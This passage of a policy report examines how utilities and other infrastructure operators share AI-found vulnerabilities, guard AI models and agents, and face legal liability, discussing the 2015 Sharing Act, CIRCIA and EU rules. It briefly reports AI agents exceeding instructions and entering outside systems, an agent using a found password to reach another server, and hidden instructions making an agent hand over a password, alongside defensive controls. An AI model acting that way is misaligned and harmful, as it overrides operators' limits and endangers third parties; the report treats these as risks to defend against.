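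The amber labels are awkward for small operators. A village water company may pay an outside firm to maintain its computers. Because that firm is neither part of the company nor one of its clients, the company would need the sender's permission before forwarding an amber warning to the people who would install the patch. An employee who pastes the warning into a commercial AI service has arguably also shared it with the service's developer, so operators need a rule about which tools staff may use to read restricted material.

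### The European counterpart

Several EU laws serve the same purpose as the American regimes. Under NIS2, the network-security directive, authorities exchanging confidential information must share only what is relevant and proportionate, and must protect the operator's commercial and security interests. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, enforcement authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess an AI system's risk. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. Public-access laws have exceptions for security and trade secrets, and people need a clearance to read classified documents, as in the United States.

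The duty to delete is an advantage because no one can steal information from an authority that no longer holds it. However, national governments decide what counts as a state secret and who gets security clearance, so a company with power plants in three countries may have to follow three sets of rules.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 could concentrate sensitive details of AI models and data on cyber threats in federal systems, which attackers might target. Tyler Fordham, who directs simulated attacks at the security company Dark Wolf, said of Gold Eagle in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* that a vast central database would attract hackers who work for foreign governments.

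SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that officials had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day. That matters for security because someone has to decide who gets an account and spot unusual account activity. The Treasury also did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

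The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, suffered a breach in November 2026. Intruders got into part of its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. Arghire (2026), in *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*, reported that FinCEN took some systems offline and gave affected banks more time to file. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, reported that FinCEN had not disclosed what information the intruders might have seen. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’* reported no evidence that they had reached FinCEN's main databases. Nothing made public suggests that the breach affected Gold Eagle.

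Congress was still concerned about the breach. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the heads of four financial regulators told a House committee on December 1 that they were being "vigilant". Banks give these regulators detailed accounts of their own weaknesses.

Two older cases are closer to what critics of Gold Eagle fear. In January 2024 intruders entered a CISA system where chemical plants had filed vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the companies that it was possible. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had used a stolen password to read its confidential bug reports. The intruder saw 53 severe vulnerabilities, ten of which had no patch at the time, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users.

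The number of unpatched flaws that a leak could expose depends on how fast software makers patch them. If a clearinghouse confirmed 500 new flaws a month and makers took three months on average to patch them, it would hold details of about 1,500 unpatched flaws at any time. Halving the patching time would cut that to about 750, even if the clearinghouse's own security stayed the same.

A theft from the store would do less harm if attackers could find the same flaws themselves. That is increasingly likely for open-source software, because anyone can read the code and examine it with a capable model. Flaws in specialised industrial equipment are more valuable to a thief, because few outsiders have the equipment or its software to examine.

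The clearinghouse could also record only the product, the severity and the state of the repair, and leave the working demonstration of an attack with the software's maker. That would make it harder to confirm flaws and spot duplicates, two of the clearinghouse's main jobs. A reasonable compromise is to hold the full report while analysts check it and then delete the dangerous parts. The names of affected operators should be kept in a separate system with different passwords.

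Europe is creating a smaller store of the same kind. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products were due to start reporting on September 11, 2026, any flaws in their products that attackers already exploit. They have 24 hours to send a first warning through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In exceptional cases, a national response team can delay passing the report to other countries. Someone who broke into the platform would find fewer secrets than in Gold Eagle, since at least one attacker already knows each flaw.

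### Theft and misuse of shared models

Partners who use a model over the internet do not receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a careless partner puts its login at risk but not normally the model itself. An outsider with that login can give the model tasks until the developer notices, while an outsider with a copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.

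Members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and reportedly did nothing worse than build simple websites. Anthropic was investigating and had found no sign that they had entered its own systems. Partners also have contractors, whose accounts could be misused in the same way.

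The risk of a compromised account rises quickly as a programme grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation gives 20 people access and each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one account is compromised that year is about 20% with 11 organisations and about 98% with 200. Real accounts are not equally or independently at risk, but a large programme should still expect a compromise and prepare to limit the damage. It can give each account a spending limit, tie it to a particular computer, and watch for unusual requests.

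Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements when a developer gives the government a covered frontier model, but it contains no such terms for trusted partners. The unpublished framework may have added some. If not, each developer sets its own. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises developers to settle confidentiality and permitted-use terms before sharing a model with the government or partners. Operators also have secrets to protect, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that officials may ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to continuing collaboration.

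When a developer hosts a model, the same control that protects it from theft also lets the developer cut off legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version of Mythos after the US export order of June 2026, while ENISA lost access.

Another drawback of hosting is that a utility must send its control software to the developer to have the model examine it. The developer may want to keep the conversation in case someone is misusing the model. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that combines automatic monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain customers' data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This reduces what a thief could take from Anthropic. But if someone steals a login and the monitoring misses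 it, investigators may need the operator's own records to find out what the thief did.

### Models on an operator's network

In 2026, AI models acting beyond their instructions entered outside organisations' computer systems, including three that Claude entered during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). An operator that connects a model to its network therefore has to guard against the model as well as thieves.

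In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, which they define as incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment without permission. An event does not count as a control incident if an outsider tricks the agent, although the damage to a pumping station could be the same.

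The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but can also apply to organisations that use them. The practices recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, routing its connections through a monitored gateway, and preparing a fast way to stop it. Staff should rehearse an incident and assess the risks before work starts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that staff should confirm they have contained an agent before letting it resume.

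In a water plant, staff could let a model read pump data but not send commands. A device called a data diode can enforce this by letting information leave the control network but not enter it. The model studies a copy of the readings on a separate computer, and a person decides whether to follow its advice. The plant should also keep mechanical and electronic safety limits that no AI system can change. These precautions make the model slower and less useful, and they would rule out tasks that need an automatic response within seconds. These drawbacks are minor for most early uses, such as planning maintenance.

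Staff need a record of the model's inputs, its suggestions and the tools it used. They should store this record where the model cannot change it. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure said that an attacker who alters the logs behind an AI system can destroy the audit trail as well as the system. He recommended locked-down copies, which is sensible advice even though his company sells storage. Operators should remove any passwords or parts of a network plan from the logs where possible, and delete old records on a fixed schedule.

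Vetting is the main protection against misuse by insiders. American grid standards already require identity and criminal-record checks for people with access to important control systems, and companies must remove a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. Operators could extend these checks to anyone who can use a covered model or change an agent's permissions, including contractors. Vetted people can still lose a password or approve a bad command, so vetting cannot replace technical limits.

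### Testing without exporting plant data

The safest way for a utility to protect its network plans is to keep them in-house. It can run a test at its own site and send the developer only the results. If a model gets 12 of 200 fault scenarios wrong, the developer needs to know what kinds of mistakes the model made, but seldom needs the names of the substations.

The developer, however, wants to keep the model's weights secret as much as the utility wants to keep its plan secret. If the model stays on the developer's computers, testing it means sending plant data there. If the model runs on the utility's computers, the weights may be easier to steal, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy. An open model avoids this conflict because its weights are already public, but it may be less capable than the model the utility wants to buy.

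A third organisation, such as a national laboratory, could test the developer's model with the utility's data on computers with no internet connection, let neither party see the other's secrets, and erase the data after the test. The laboratory would be another target for thieves. Both parties would also need to trust it and wait for a place, so this arrangement would suit a few important tests better than routine ones.

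For many purposes, the tester does not need real plans. The tester can use a mock plant with common controllers and an invented layout to check whether a model handles industrial equipment safely, and researchers can publish the results. The utility can then run a smaller test on its own site to cover features specific to its network. Removing names from a real plan offers weaker protection, because the pattern of lines and substations may still match a public map.

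The operator's staff may also grade their own test too generously, especially if managers have already bought the model. An outside engineer could check a sample of answers on site and leave without copies. That gives regulators more reason to trust the score and exposes much less than sending them every scenario.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy protects operators from attackers but also leaves some operators unprepared. A trusted partner may learn months before other operators that a new model can break a common type of controller. If a nondisclosure agreement bars the partner from warning the others, they will not know to disconnect their controllers or order replacements.

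Secrecy about a flaw is most justified before the maker releases a patch. After that, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what changed, and secrecy mostly hurts operators who do not know that the patch is urgent. CISA or an information-sharing centre should therefore have a warning ready to release with the patch, even if the original report remains secret.

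Officials can recommend a precaution before a patch exists without describing the flaw. For example, they could tell every user of a controller to block outside connections to it for a month. Attackers would learn that the product probably has a problem, so such a warning makes most sense when the precaution is easy and many operators can take it quickly.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the NSA's assessments, as Liu objected in her paper for the Federation of American Scientists. Operators can't tell whether a test included equipment like theirs or how long it lasted. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear who has access to the unpublished framework and whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

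Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the classified tests and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A developer could still be surprised if the public screen and the secret tests gave different results, but it would know more than it does now.

Unlike a public summary, a test report for operators needs to give the exact version of the model, the type of equipment, the number of attempts and failures, the human help involved, and whether defenders were present. These details can be shared without revealing a network plan or a method of attack. A summary could still help attackers choose a model, so officials might delay releasing one about a dangerous capability until the developer had improved its safeguards. A delay with a fixed end date would be easier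 to justify than indefinite silence, because operators would know when they could compare their own risks with the results.

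## Legal liability of operators that take part

An operator that shares what it knows about a software flaw can be sued for doing so. If hackers later exploit the flaw, customers can also use that knowledge as evidence that the operator should have acted. American law protects operators fairly well against suits over sharing, but hardly at all against suits over known flaws they left unfixed. Most of the protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act), which was due to expire on December 11, 2026.

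### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attacker's probing of a network, a way around a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused or could cause. A defensive measure is an action, device or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A firewall rule that blocks a hacker's address qualifies, but a program that wipes the hacker's computer does not, because the definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems without their consent. Both definitions are now in section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, separate from the rest of the Act.

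Private organisations, including AI developers, may share this information with the government or with each other. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving the information in line with the Act, or for monitoring a computer system for security. Publicly owned electricity, gas and water services count as private entities under the Act, so a town's waterworks has the same protection as a listed company.

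Before sharing, the operator must remove any information that it knows identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat. For example, it must delete the names of night-shift workers from a log of an intrusion into a pump controller. It must also protect shared information against unauthorised access, and it needs written consent to monitor someone else's system.

When an operator shares information electronically with the federal government, the protection from lawsuits normally applies only if the report goes through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, in practice by CISA. The Act makes exceptions for follow-up discussions of an earlier report and for an operator's communications with its own regulator. The Treasury leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and CISA helps to run it. A report sent there may well count as going through CISA's process,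 but officials do not appear to have confirmed this, so an operator would be safer getting confirmation in writing.

Competitors can exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent or investigate attacks, without breaking antitrust law. This exemption does not allow them to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Power companies could therefore warn each other about a dangerous flaw in a supplier's model, but could not agree to stop buying from that supplier.

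Governments may not use shared indicators to regulate an operator's lawful activities, for instance by opening an enforcement action, but they may use them when writing cybersecurity rules. If the operator broke a rule by not patching a flaw, whether its activities were "lawful" is open to dispute. A regulator can also find the flaw through its own audit.

The Act authorises operators to deploy defensive measures on their own systems, but its ban on lawsuits covers only monitoring and sharing. If a telecoms company's new firewall rule accidentally cut off a hospital's alarms, the hospital might still be able to sue. A legal note on Mondaq nonetheless lists deploying defensive measures among the activities the Act protects from liability.

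### How the Act applies to AI

A vulnerability found by an AI model qualifies as a cyber threat indicator, because the definition includes vulnerabilities regardless of how they are found. But the definition covers only the information needed to describe or identify the vulnerability. A utility can name the product and version and explain how an attacker would get in, but it may lose the protection for a full network plan attached to the report.

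Reports about how a model behaves are harder to classify. If hidden instructions in a document can make an AI agent hand over a password, the utility can report that as a vulnerability, because it helps an attacker get past a security control. If the agent misreads an alarm and closes a valve, there is no attacker and no security control to defeat, so the report probably falls outside the Act. The utility could still send the report, but would have to rely on its contract and ordinary law if the developer claimed the report was false and had cost it sales.

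Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he favours adding threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

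The Act does not protect a decision to leave a flaw unpatched, because that is neither monitoring nor sharing. If a utility tells CISA that it will wait until its next planned shutdown to patch a flaw, the Act may protect it from a suit over sharing that information, but it does not protect it from a suit over the delay.

The Act also leaves contractual obligations in force. A trusted partner that signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer could not safely rely on the Act when warning other operators about what the model had found.

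### Short extensions and the fight over renewal

The Act's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore protected later, but they could not have counted on that when they shared it.

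That renewal ran until September 30, 2026, which older guides such as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) still give as the expiry date. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the later extension to December 11. If the Act lapses again, its protections will continue for earlier sharing but not for new exchanges, as Mayer Brown (2025) explained during the first lapse. If it lapsed after December 11, a utility that reported a flaw on December 12 would be covered only if another renewal applied retroactively.

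Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk reports that it would also define AI, update the sharing procedures and deal with AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Thirty-five industry groups, including those for banks, energy companies, hospitals and water utilities, urged Congress in a November 1 letter to keep the section. They argued that defenders can share information quickly only if they are sure of the law. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate voted 50–46 on whether to begin debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget, not to the Sharing Act.

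Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a separate long-term renewal because he wants it to ban officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His concern comes partly from CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. According to Roll Call, Senator Gary Peters, who has proposed two ten-year renewals, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency, which has the same initials. Paul's ban might have merit, but denying protection to a water utility that reports a flaw does little for free speech online, and Congress could pass the ban separately.

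GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, gave supporters of renewal another argument. It listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a main reason companies hesitate to voluntarily share information about AI tools. GAO also found that companies struggled to report AI-specific threats under a law older than generative AI. The report did not mention that the Act was about to expire.

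Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on December 3 towards a bill that would fund the government after December 11. He said the defence bill could pass if it had another bill "to ride on" (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Some leaders of the appropriations committees opposed combining the two, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). As of December 4, Congress did not appear to have extended the Act again, and it was not publicly clear whether the combined bill would include Section 1706.

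A long-term renewal may have a better chance in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* names Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, as the incoming chair of Paul's committee.

### A hypothetical breach on day 45

On day 0 a listed electricity company learns from a Gold Eagle warning that outsiders can get into its control software without a password. The software's maker has released a patch, but the company has to stop the control system to install it, and its next maintenance window is on day 90. It decides to wait until then and does nothing else. On day 45 a hacker gets in, cuts power to 100,000 customers for eight hours and steals their account records.

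Customers who sue for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their losses. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Courts seldom do this calculation, but the formula helps to show what the warning changes.

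Suppose a breach would cause $40 million in losses and the flaw creates a 30% chance of one before day 90. Blocking outside access would reduce that chance to 3%, and an immediate patch would reduce it to zero.

| Hypothetical choice on day 0 | Cost of precaution | Expected loss before day 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until day 90 | $0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| Block outside access and patch on day 90 | $50,000 | $1.2 million | $1.25 million |
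| Stop the system and patch at once | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

On these figures, the company could reasonably have waited until day 90 to install the patch, but it should have blocked outside access in the meantime. If the hacker had got in despite a block, the company would have had a good defence. In a real case, the estimates would be much less certain, and a block might stop engineers from responding to a fault. A company should therefore write down on day 0 why it is waiting and what it is doing to limit the danger.

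The warning makes the company's knowledge easy to prove. Without it, customers would have to show that a careful company would have found the flaw. Under the 2015 Sharing Act, receiving an indicator creates no duty to warn or act. Customers therefore cannot base a claim on the Act itself, but they can probably still use the warning as evidence of carelessness under state law.

On March 8, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned companies, including the credit bureau Equifax, about a flaw for which a patch already existed. Equifax left one of its systems unpatched, and in May hackers entered and stole data on about 147 million people. The warning was part of the case that federal and state authorities brought against Equifax, which agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle.

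An operator cannot avoid this risk simply by staying out of Gold Eagle. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Tugs did not yet customarily carry radios, but radios were cheap and useful. The 2015 Sharing Act does not make an operator liable for declining to take part, but if AI scanning becomes cheap and common, a court could still decide that a careful utility would have used it.

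Victims of a power cut often cannot recover their losses even if the utility was careless. Many courts bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a utility's terms of service may exclude liability unless it was grossly negligent. After the New York blackout of 1977, courts found that Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent and let customers recover damages. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs, because the contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord, not him. If a utility is warned of a flaw and leaves it open for 45 days, that is better evidence of gross negligence than a flaw it didn't know about, so the warning could remove the utility's strongest protection, the exclusion in its terms of service.

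### Investors, regulators and insurers

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The company normally has nothing to disclose under these rules on day 0, because a flaw is not an incident. After day 45 it would have to assess the power cut and the theft together.

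Knowledge of the flaw can also make the company's other statements misleading. If its annual report appeared on day 20 and said that the company promptly fixed serious flaws, shareholders could argue that managers knew this was untrue. The commission sued the software maker SolarWinds in 2023 partly over a public description of its security. A judge dismissed most of the case but let that claim proceed, and the commission dropped it in 2025. Companies should therefore have the staff who receive Gold Eagle warnings talk to those who write to investors.

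On the main American grid, the security standard CIP-007 requires companies to assess new patches for their more important control systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk. Assessing a patch sooner is safer, but it brings this legal deadline forward. A company that assesses a patch on day 0 has until day 35 to install it or write a plan, while one that waits until day 35 to assess it has until day 70. If a hacker broke in between those two deadlines and neither company had done either, only the first would be in breach.

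Penalties under the grid standards can exceed $1 million per violation per day, though regulators usually reduce them for companies that report their own mistakes. A written plan to block access and patch on day 90 would have met the standard and helped the company in court.

Business customers may have their own claims. A factory's supply contract might require reasonable security or prompt notice of a serious risk. Such contracts often excuse failures caused by events outside the supplier's control, but a supplier that knew of the open login for 45 days and could have closed it would have difficulty arguing that an attack was beyond its control.

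A cyber insurance policy might cover the losses, but only if the company was honest when it applied. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sought to cancel a customer's policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The two sides agreed to void the policy. A utility that promised to patch within 30 days may face a similar dispute if it takes 90 days to patch its control systems.

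The insurer Chubb has offered terms that fully cover losses from an unpatched flaw until 45 days after the flaw is published in the national vulnerability database, after which the customer bears a growing share. If publication was on day 0, full cover would have ended on day 45, just as the hacker arrived, and by day 90 the company would have borne more of any loss. If the company learned of the flaw privately before publication, the 45 days would not yet have started. Many policies also exclude some attacks by foreign states, a serious gap for power and water companies.

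### Permission to scan

An operator needs permission to scan systems for security flaws with an AI model. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A hospital can authorise a scan of its own servers, but not of a supplier's cloud service or a device that the supplier still controls. The permission should be in writing, list the systems, dates and methods, and specify whether the model may only look for flaws or also try to exploit them.

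The Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. This helps researchers whose permission is unclear, but it is only a policy. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a supplier from suing for damages after losing at least $5,000 within a year.

AI agents make it harder to stay within the permission. Suppose a hospital lets an agent scan its network, and the agent uses a password it finds there to enter an outside laboratory's server. The hospital could argue that it did not intend the intrusion, which is a good defence to a criminal charge. This defence is much weaker if staff saw what the agent was doing and let it continue. The laboratory could also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. Technical limits on the agent's connections therefore protect the hospital better than telling the agent to stay on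 the hospital's network.

Operators may also face liability for copying or taking apart a supplier's software. American copyright rules allow people to bypass software locks for good-faith security research under certain conditions, but a licence may still forbid reverse engineering. A utility that wants to scan a controller with AI should ask the supplier for the right to do so when it buys the equipment.

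### The developer's contract

The contracts between developers and trusted partners are not public, and Executive Order 14409 does not set their liability terms. In their standard business terms, large AI developers usually promise little about the accuracy of a model's output and limit their liability to about what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under such terms, if the electricity company had paid $60,000 in that period for a model that wrongly classified the company's login page as safe, it could recover at most about $60,000 of a $40 million loss from the developer.

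Operators should look for contract terms on notice of changes to the model, false results, damage caused by an agent, and use of the operator's data. They should also ask for permission to warn the software's maker, CISA and other affected operators about what the model finds. Without that permission, sharing a warning could breach a nondisclosure clause, even though the operator's own customers might later fault it for withholding the warning.

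A developer has a reasonable case for capping its liability, because it cannot see the customer's plant or control how staff use the results. A utility that lets an untested agent operate its breakers should bear much of the risk. But the cap normally applies even when the developer is at fault, which leaves the operator with losses it could not have prevented. Small operators will rarely have the bargaining power to raise the cap.

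### What CIRCIA does for those who report

If CISA's final rule is in force when the electricity company reports the breach on day 45, a different law, CIRCIA, will protect the report. Under that law, nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a required report. The report and documents written solely to prepare it cannot be used as evidence in court. Regulators may not use information obtained solely through the report to take action against the company, unless they let companies meet the regulators' own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Voluntary incident reports to CISA get the same protections.

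These protections do not cover the breach. Customers can still obtain the Gold Eagle warning, the server logs and the emails in which managers decided to wait, because all of these existed for other reasons. The company's lawyers should keep drafts of the report separate from its investigation files, or they may find it hard to show which documents were written solely for CISA.

If the company fails to report and CISA has to subpoena it, the company loses much of the benefit, and CISA can pass evidence of possible violations to prosecutors or regulators. The arrangement favors companies that are open about a breach, but it gives them no credit in court for having taken part in Gold Eagle beforehand.

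European law offers less protection. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but the directive does not generally prevent the report from being used in court.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new product liability directive is due to apply, through national laws, to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it.

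The directive will affect most operators through their suppliers. A maker can be liable if a product lacks a security update that was within the maker's control, even if a hacker also contributed to the harm. Suppose the maker released the patch but the utility did not install it, and the unpatched flaw led to a fire in a customer's home. If the product was defective when sold, the customer could claim the full loss from the maker, which might then seek a contribution from the utility under national law. What the utility knew on day 0 could matter in that second dispute.

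A utility cannot claim its own losses under the directive, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used solely for business is not covered. For those losses, it still has to rely on its contract with the maker.

An operator can also become liable as a maker if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service, for example by connecting an AI agent to a safety system designed for human control. Electricity is also a product under the directive. In 2014, under the older rules, Germany's highest civil court held a network company liable without fault for a surge that damaged household appliances. If an AI agent caused such a surge, the company might be liable even if it had tested the agent carefully. This reasoning does not apply to a power cut, because the company has delivered no defective electricity.

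Negligence claims remain mostly a matter of national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether to give operators broader immunity

The case for immunity is that an operator that reports a flaw bears the legal risk, while others get most of the benefit. Its lawyers may therefore delay a warning that could protect hundreds of similar plants. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the 2015 Sharing Act a foundation of joint cyber defence by companies and the government. The 35 industry groups add that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws at machine speed, so waiting for legal advice does more harm than it used to.

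There is little evidence that the lapses reduced sharing much. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Members of his alliance already had agreements and were used to sharing, so the law probably affects them less than it would a utility considering its first report to Gold Eagle.

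A law can give operators immunity for sharing information without giving them immunity for failing to fix security weaknesses. For example, hackers who breached an electricity company might cause $40 million in losses, of which the company would bear only $5 million. A $3 million measure that cut the chance of a breach from 30% to 3% would prevent an average of $10.8 million in losses, including $1.35 million of the company's own. If the company were immune from suits and penalties, it would have a financial reason to skip the measure, although its customers would lose far more than it saved.

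Lawsuits do not fully correct this, since many victims of a power cut cannot sue successfully. Penalties and inspections therefore matter more, which is a reason to be wary of removing them. Operators can fairly reply that a rule that penalizes them for knowing about flaws gives them a reason not to scan for them. If the company had never looked for flaws or joined Gold Eagle, its customers would have had less evidence against it and its systems would have been less safe.

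Lawmakers could reduce that problem without excusing neglect by giving a legal defence to operators that share a flaw promptly, limit access to the affected system where that is safe, and install the patch at the next reasonable opportunity. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies defend themselves in some data-breach lawsuits by showing that they followed a recognised security framework. A similar rule for infrastructure would have protected the electricity company if it had blocked outside access and waited until day 90, but not if it had done nothing.

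Such a defence would also need deadlines that small operators with few staff could meet. Otherwise these operators would have a reason to avoid the warnings.

Under the ROOT CAUSE Act proposed by House Republicans, a board at CISA would study major cyber incidents, including AI-enabled attacks, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Operators might speak more openly to such a board than to a regulator. But for operators to keep an incentive to fix problems, the law would have to let victims use an operator's own records to prove their case.

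## Proposals for a permanent or compulsory role

American operators take part in the oversight of AI models almost entirely by choice, under an executive order that any president can revoke, as President Trump did with the 2023 order. By December 2026 there were four main ideas for expanding their role or making it more secure. The White House and some industry groups want to expand the voluntary partnership. An advocacy group wants the government to treat AI itself as critical infrastructure, and a think tank wants operators to prepare for the risks of the AI they use. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory reviews of models before release, but the bills, as reported, give operators no formal part in the reviews.

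Some entries in the table are inferences about how a design would work, not terms that its supporters have written.

| Design | What operators would do | Who would run it | Cost to operators | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Share flaws and use AI defences | Several agencies and industry bodies | Staff time and part of the price of tools | Anyone can stay silent or leave |
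| AI as a critical-infrastructure sector | Plan jointly with AI companies | CISA, if the plan's authors get their way | Mostly staff time | The lead agency coordinates but cannot enforce |
| Resilience agenda | Prepare for AI to fail before relying on it | Governments and the operators themselves | Backup systems, training and slower adoption | Nobody checks the preparations |
| Compulsory review before release | Nothing formal | The Commerce Department, the NSA or licensed assessors | Later access, or the sudden loss of a model | Reviewers miss dangers specific to plants |

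### A larger voluntary partnership

In April 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published a plan for a larger partnership, Kertai and Castro's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*. It proposes joint test environments in which models face realistic cyberattacks, early warnings about new AI-enabled methods of attack, and security guidance that NIST and CISA keep up to date. Kertai and Castro say this work needs operators, but they describe the test environments as a place for agencies and developers, and the early warnings would go to agencies.

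They also want Congress to create a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. If 10,000 operators shared the money equally and the government matched their spending dollar for dollar, each would get $50,000, but only after spending $50,000 of its own, which a village waterworks may not have. A single payment is also better suited to a one-off scan than to the salaries of people who install patches every month.

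The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, represents Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a House hearing on June 4 that he would not advocate specific policies. The main priority he set out was to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones. He also wanted clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public.

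Meserole is probably right that people share information faster through channels they already trust. The argument also serves the forum's interests, because it runs one of those channels for its members. He thinks small operators in water, energy, health care and local government are especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. Those operators do not belong to the forum, so they depend on its members or the government to pass warnings on.

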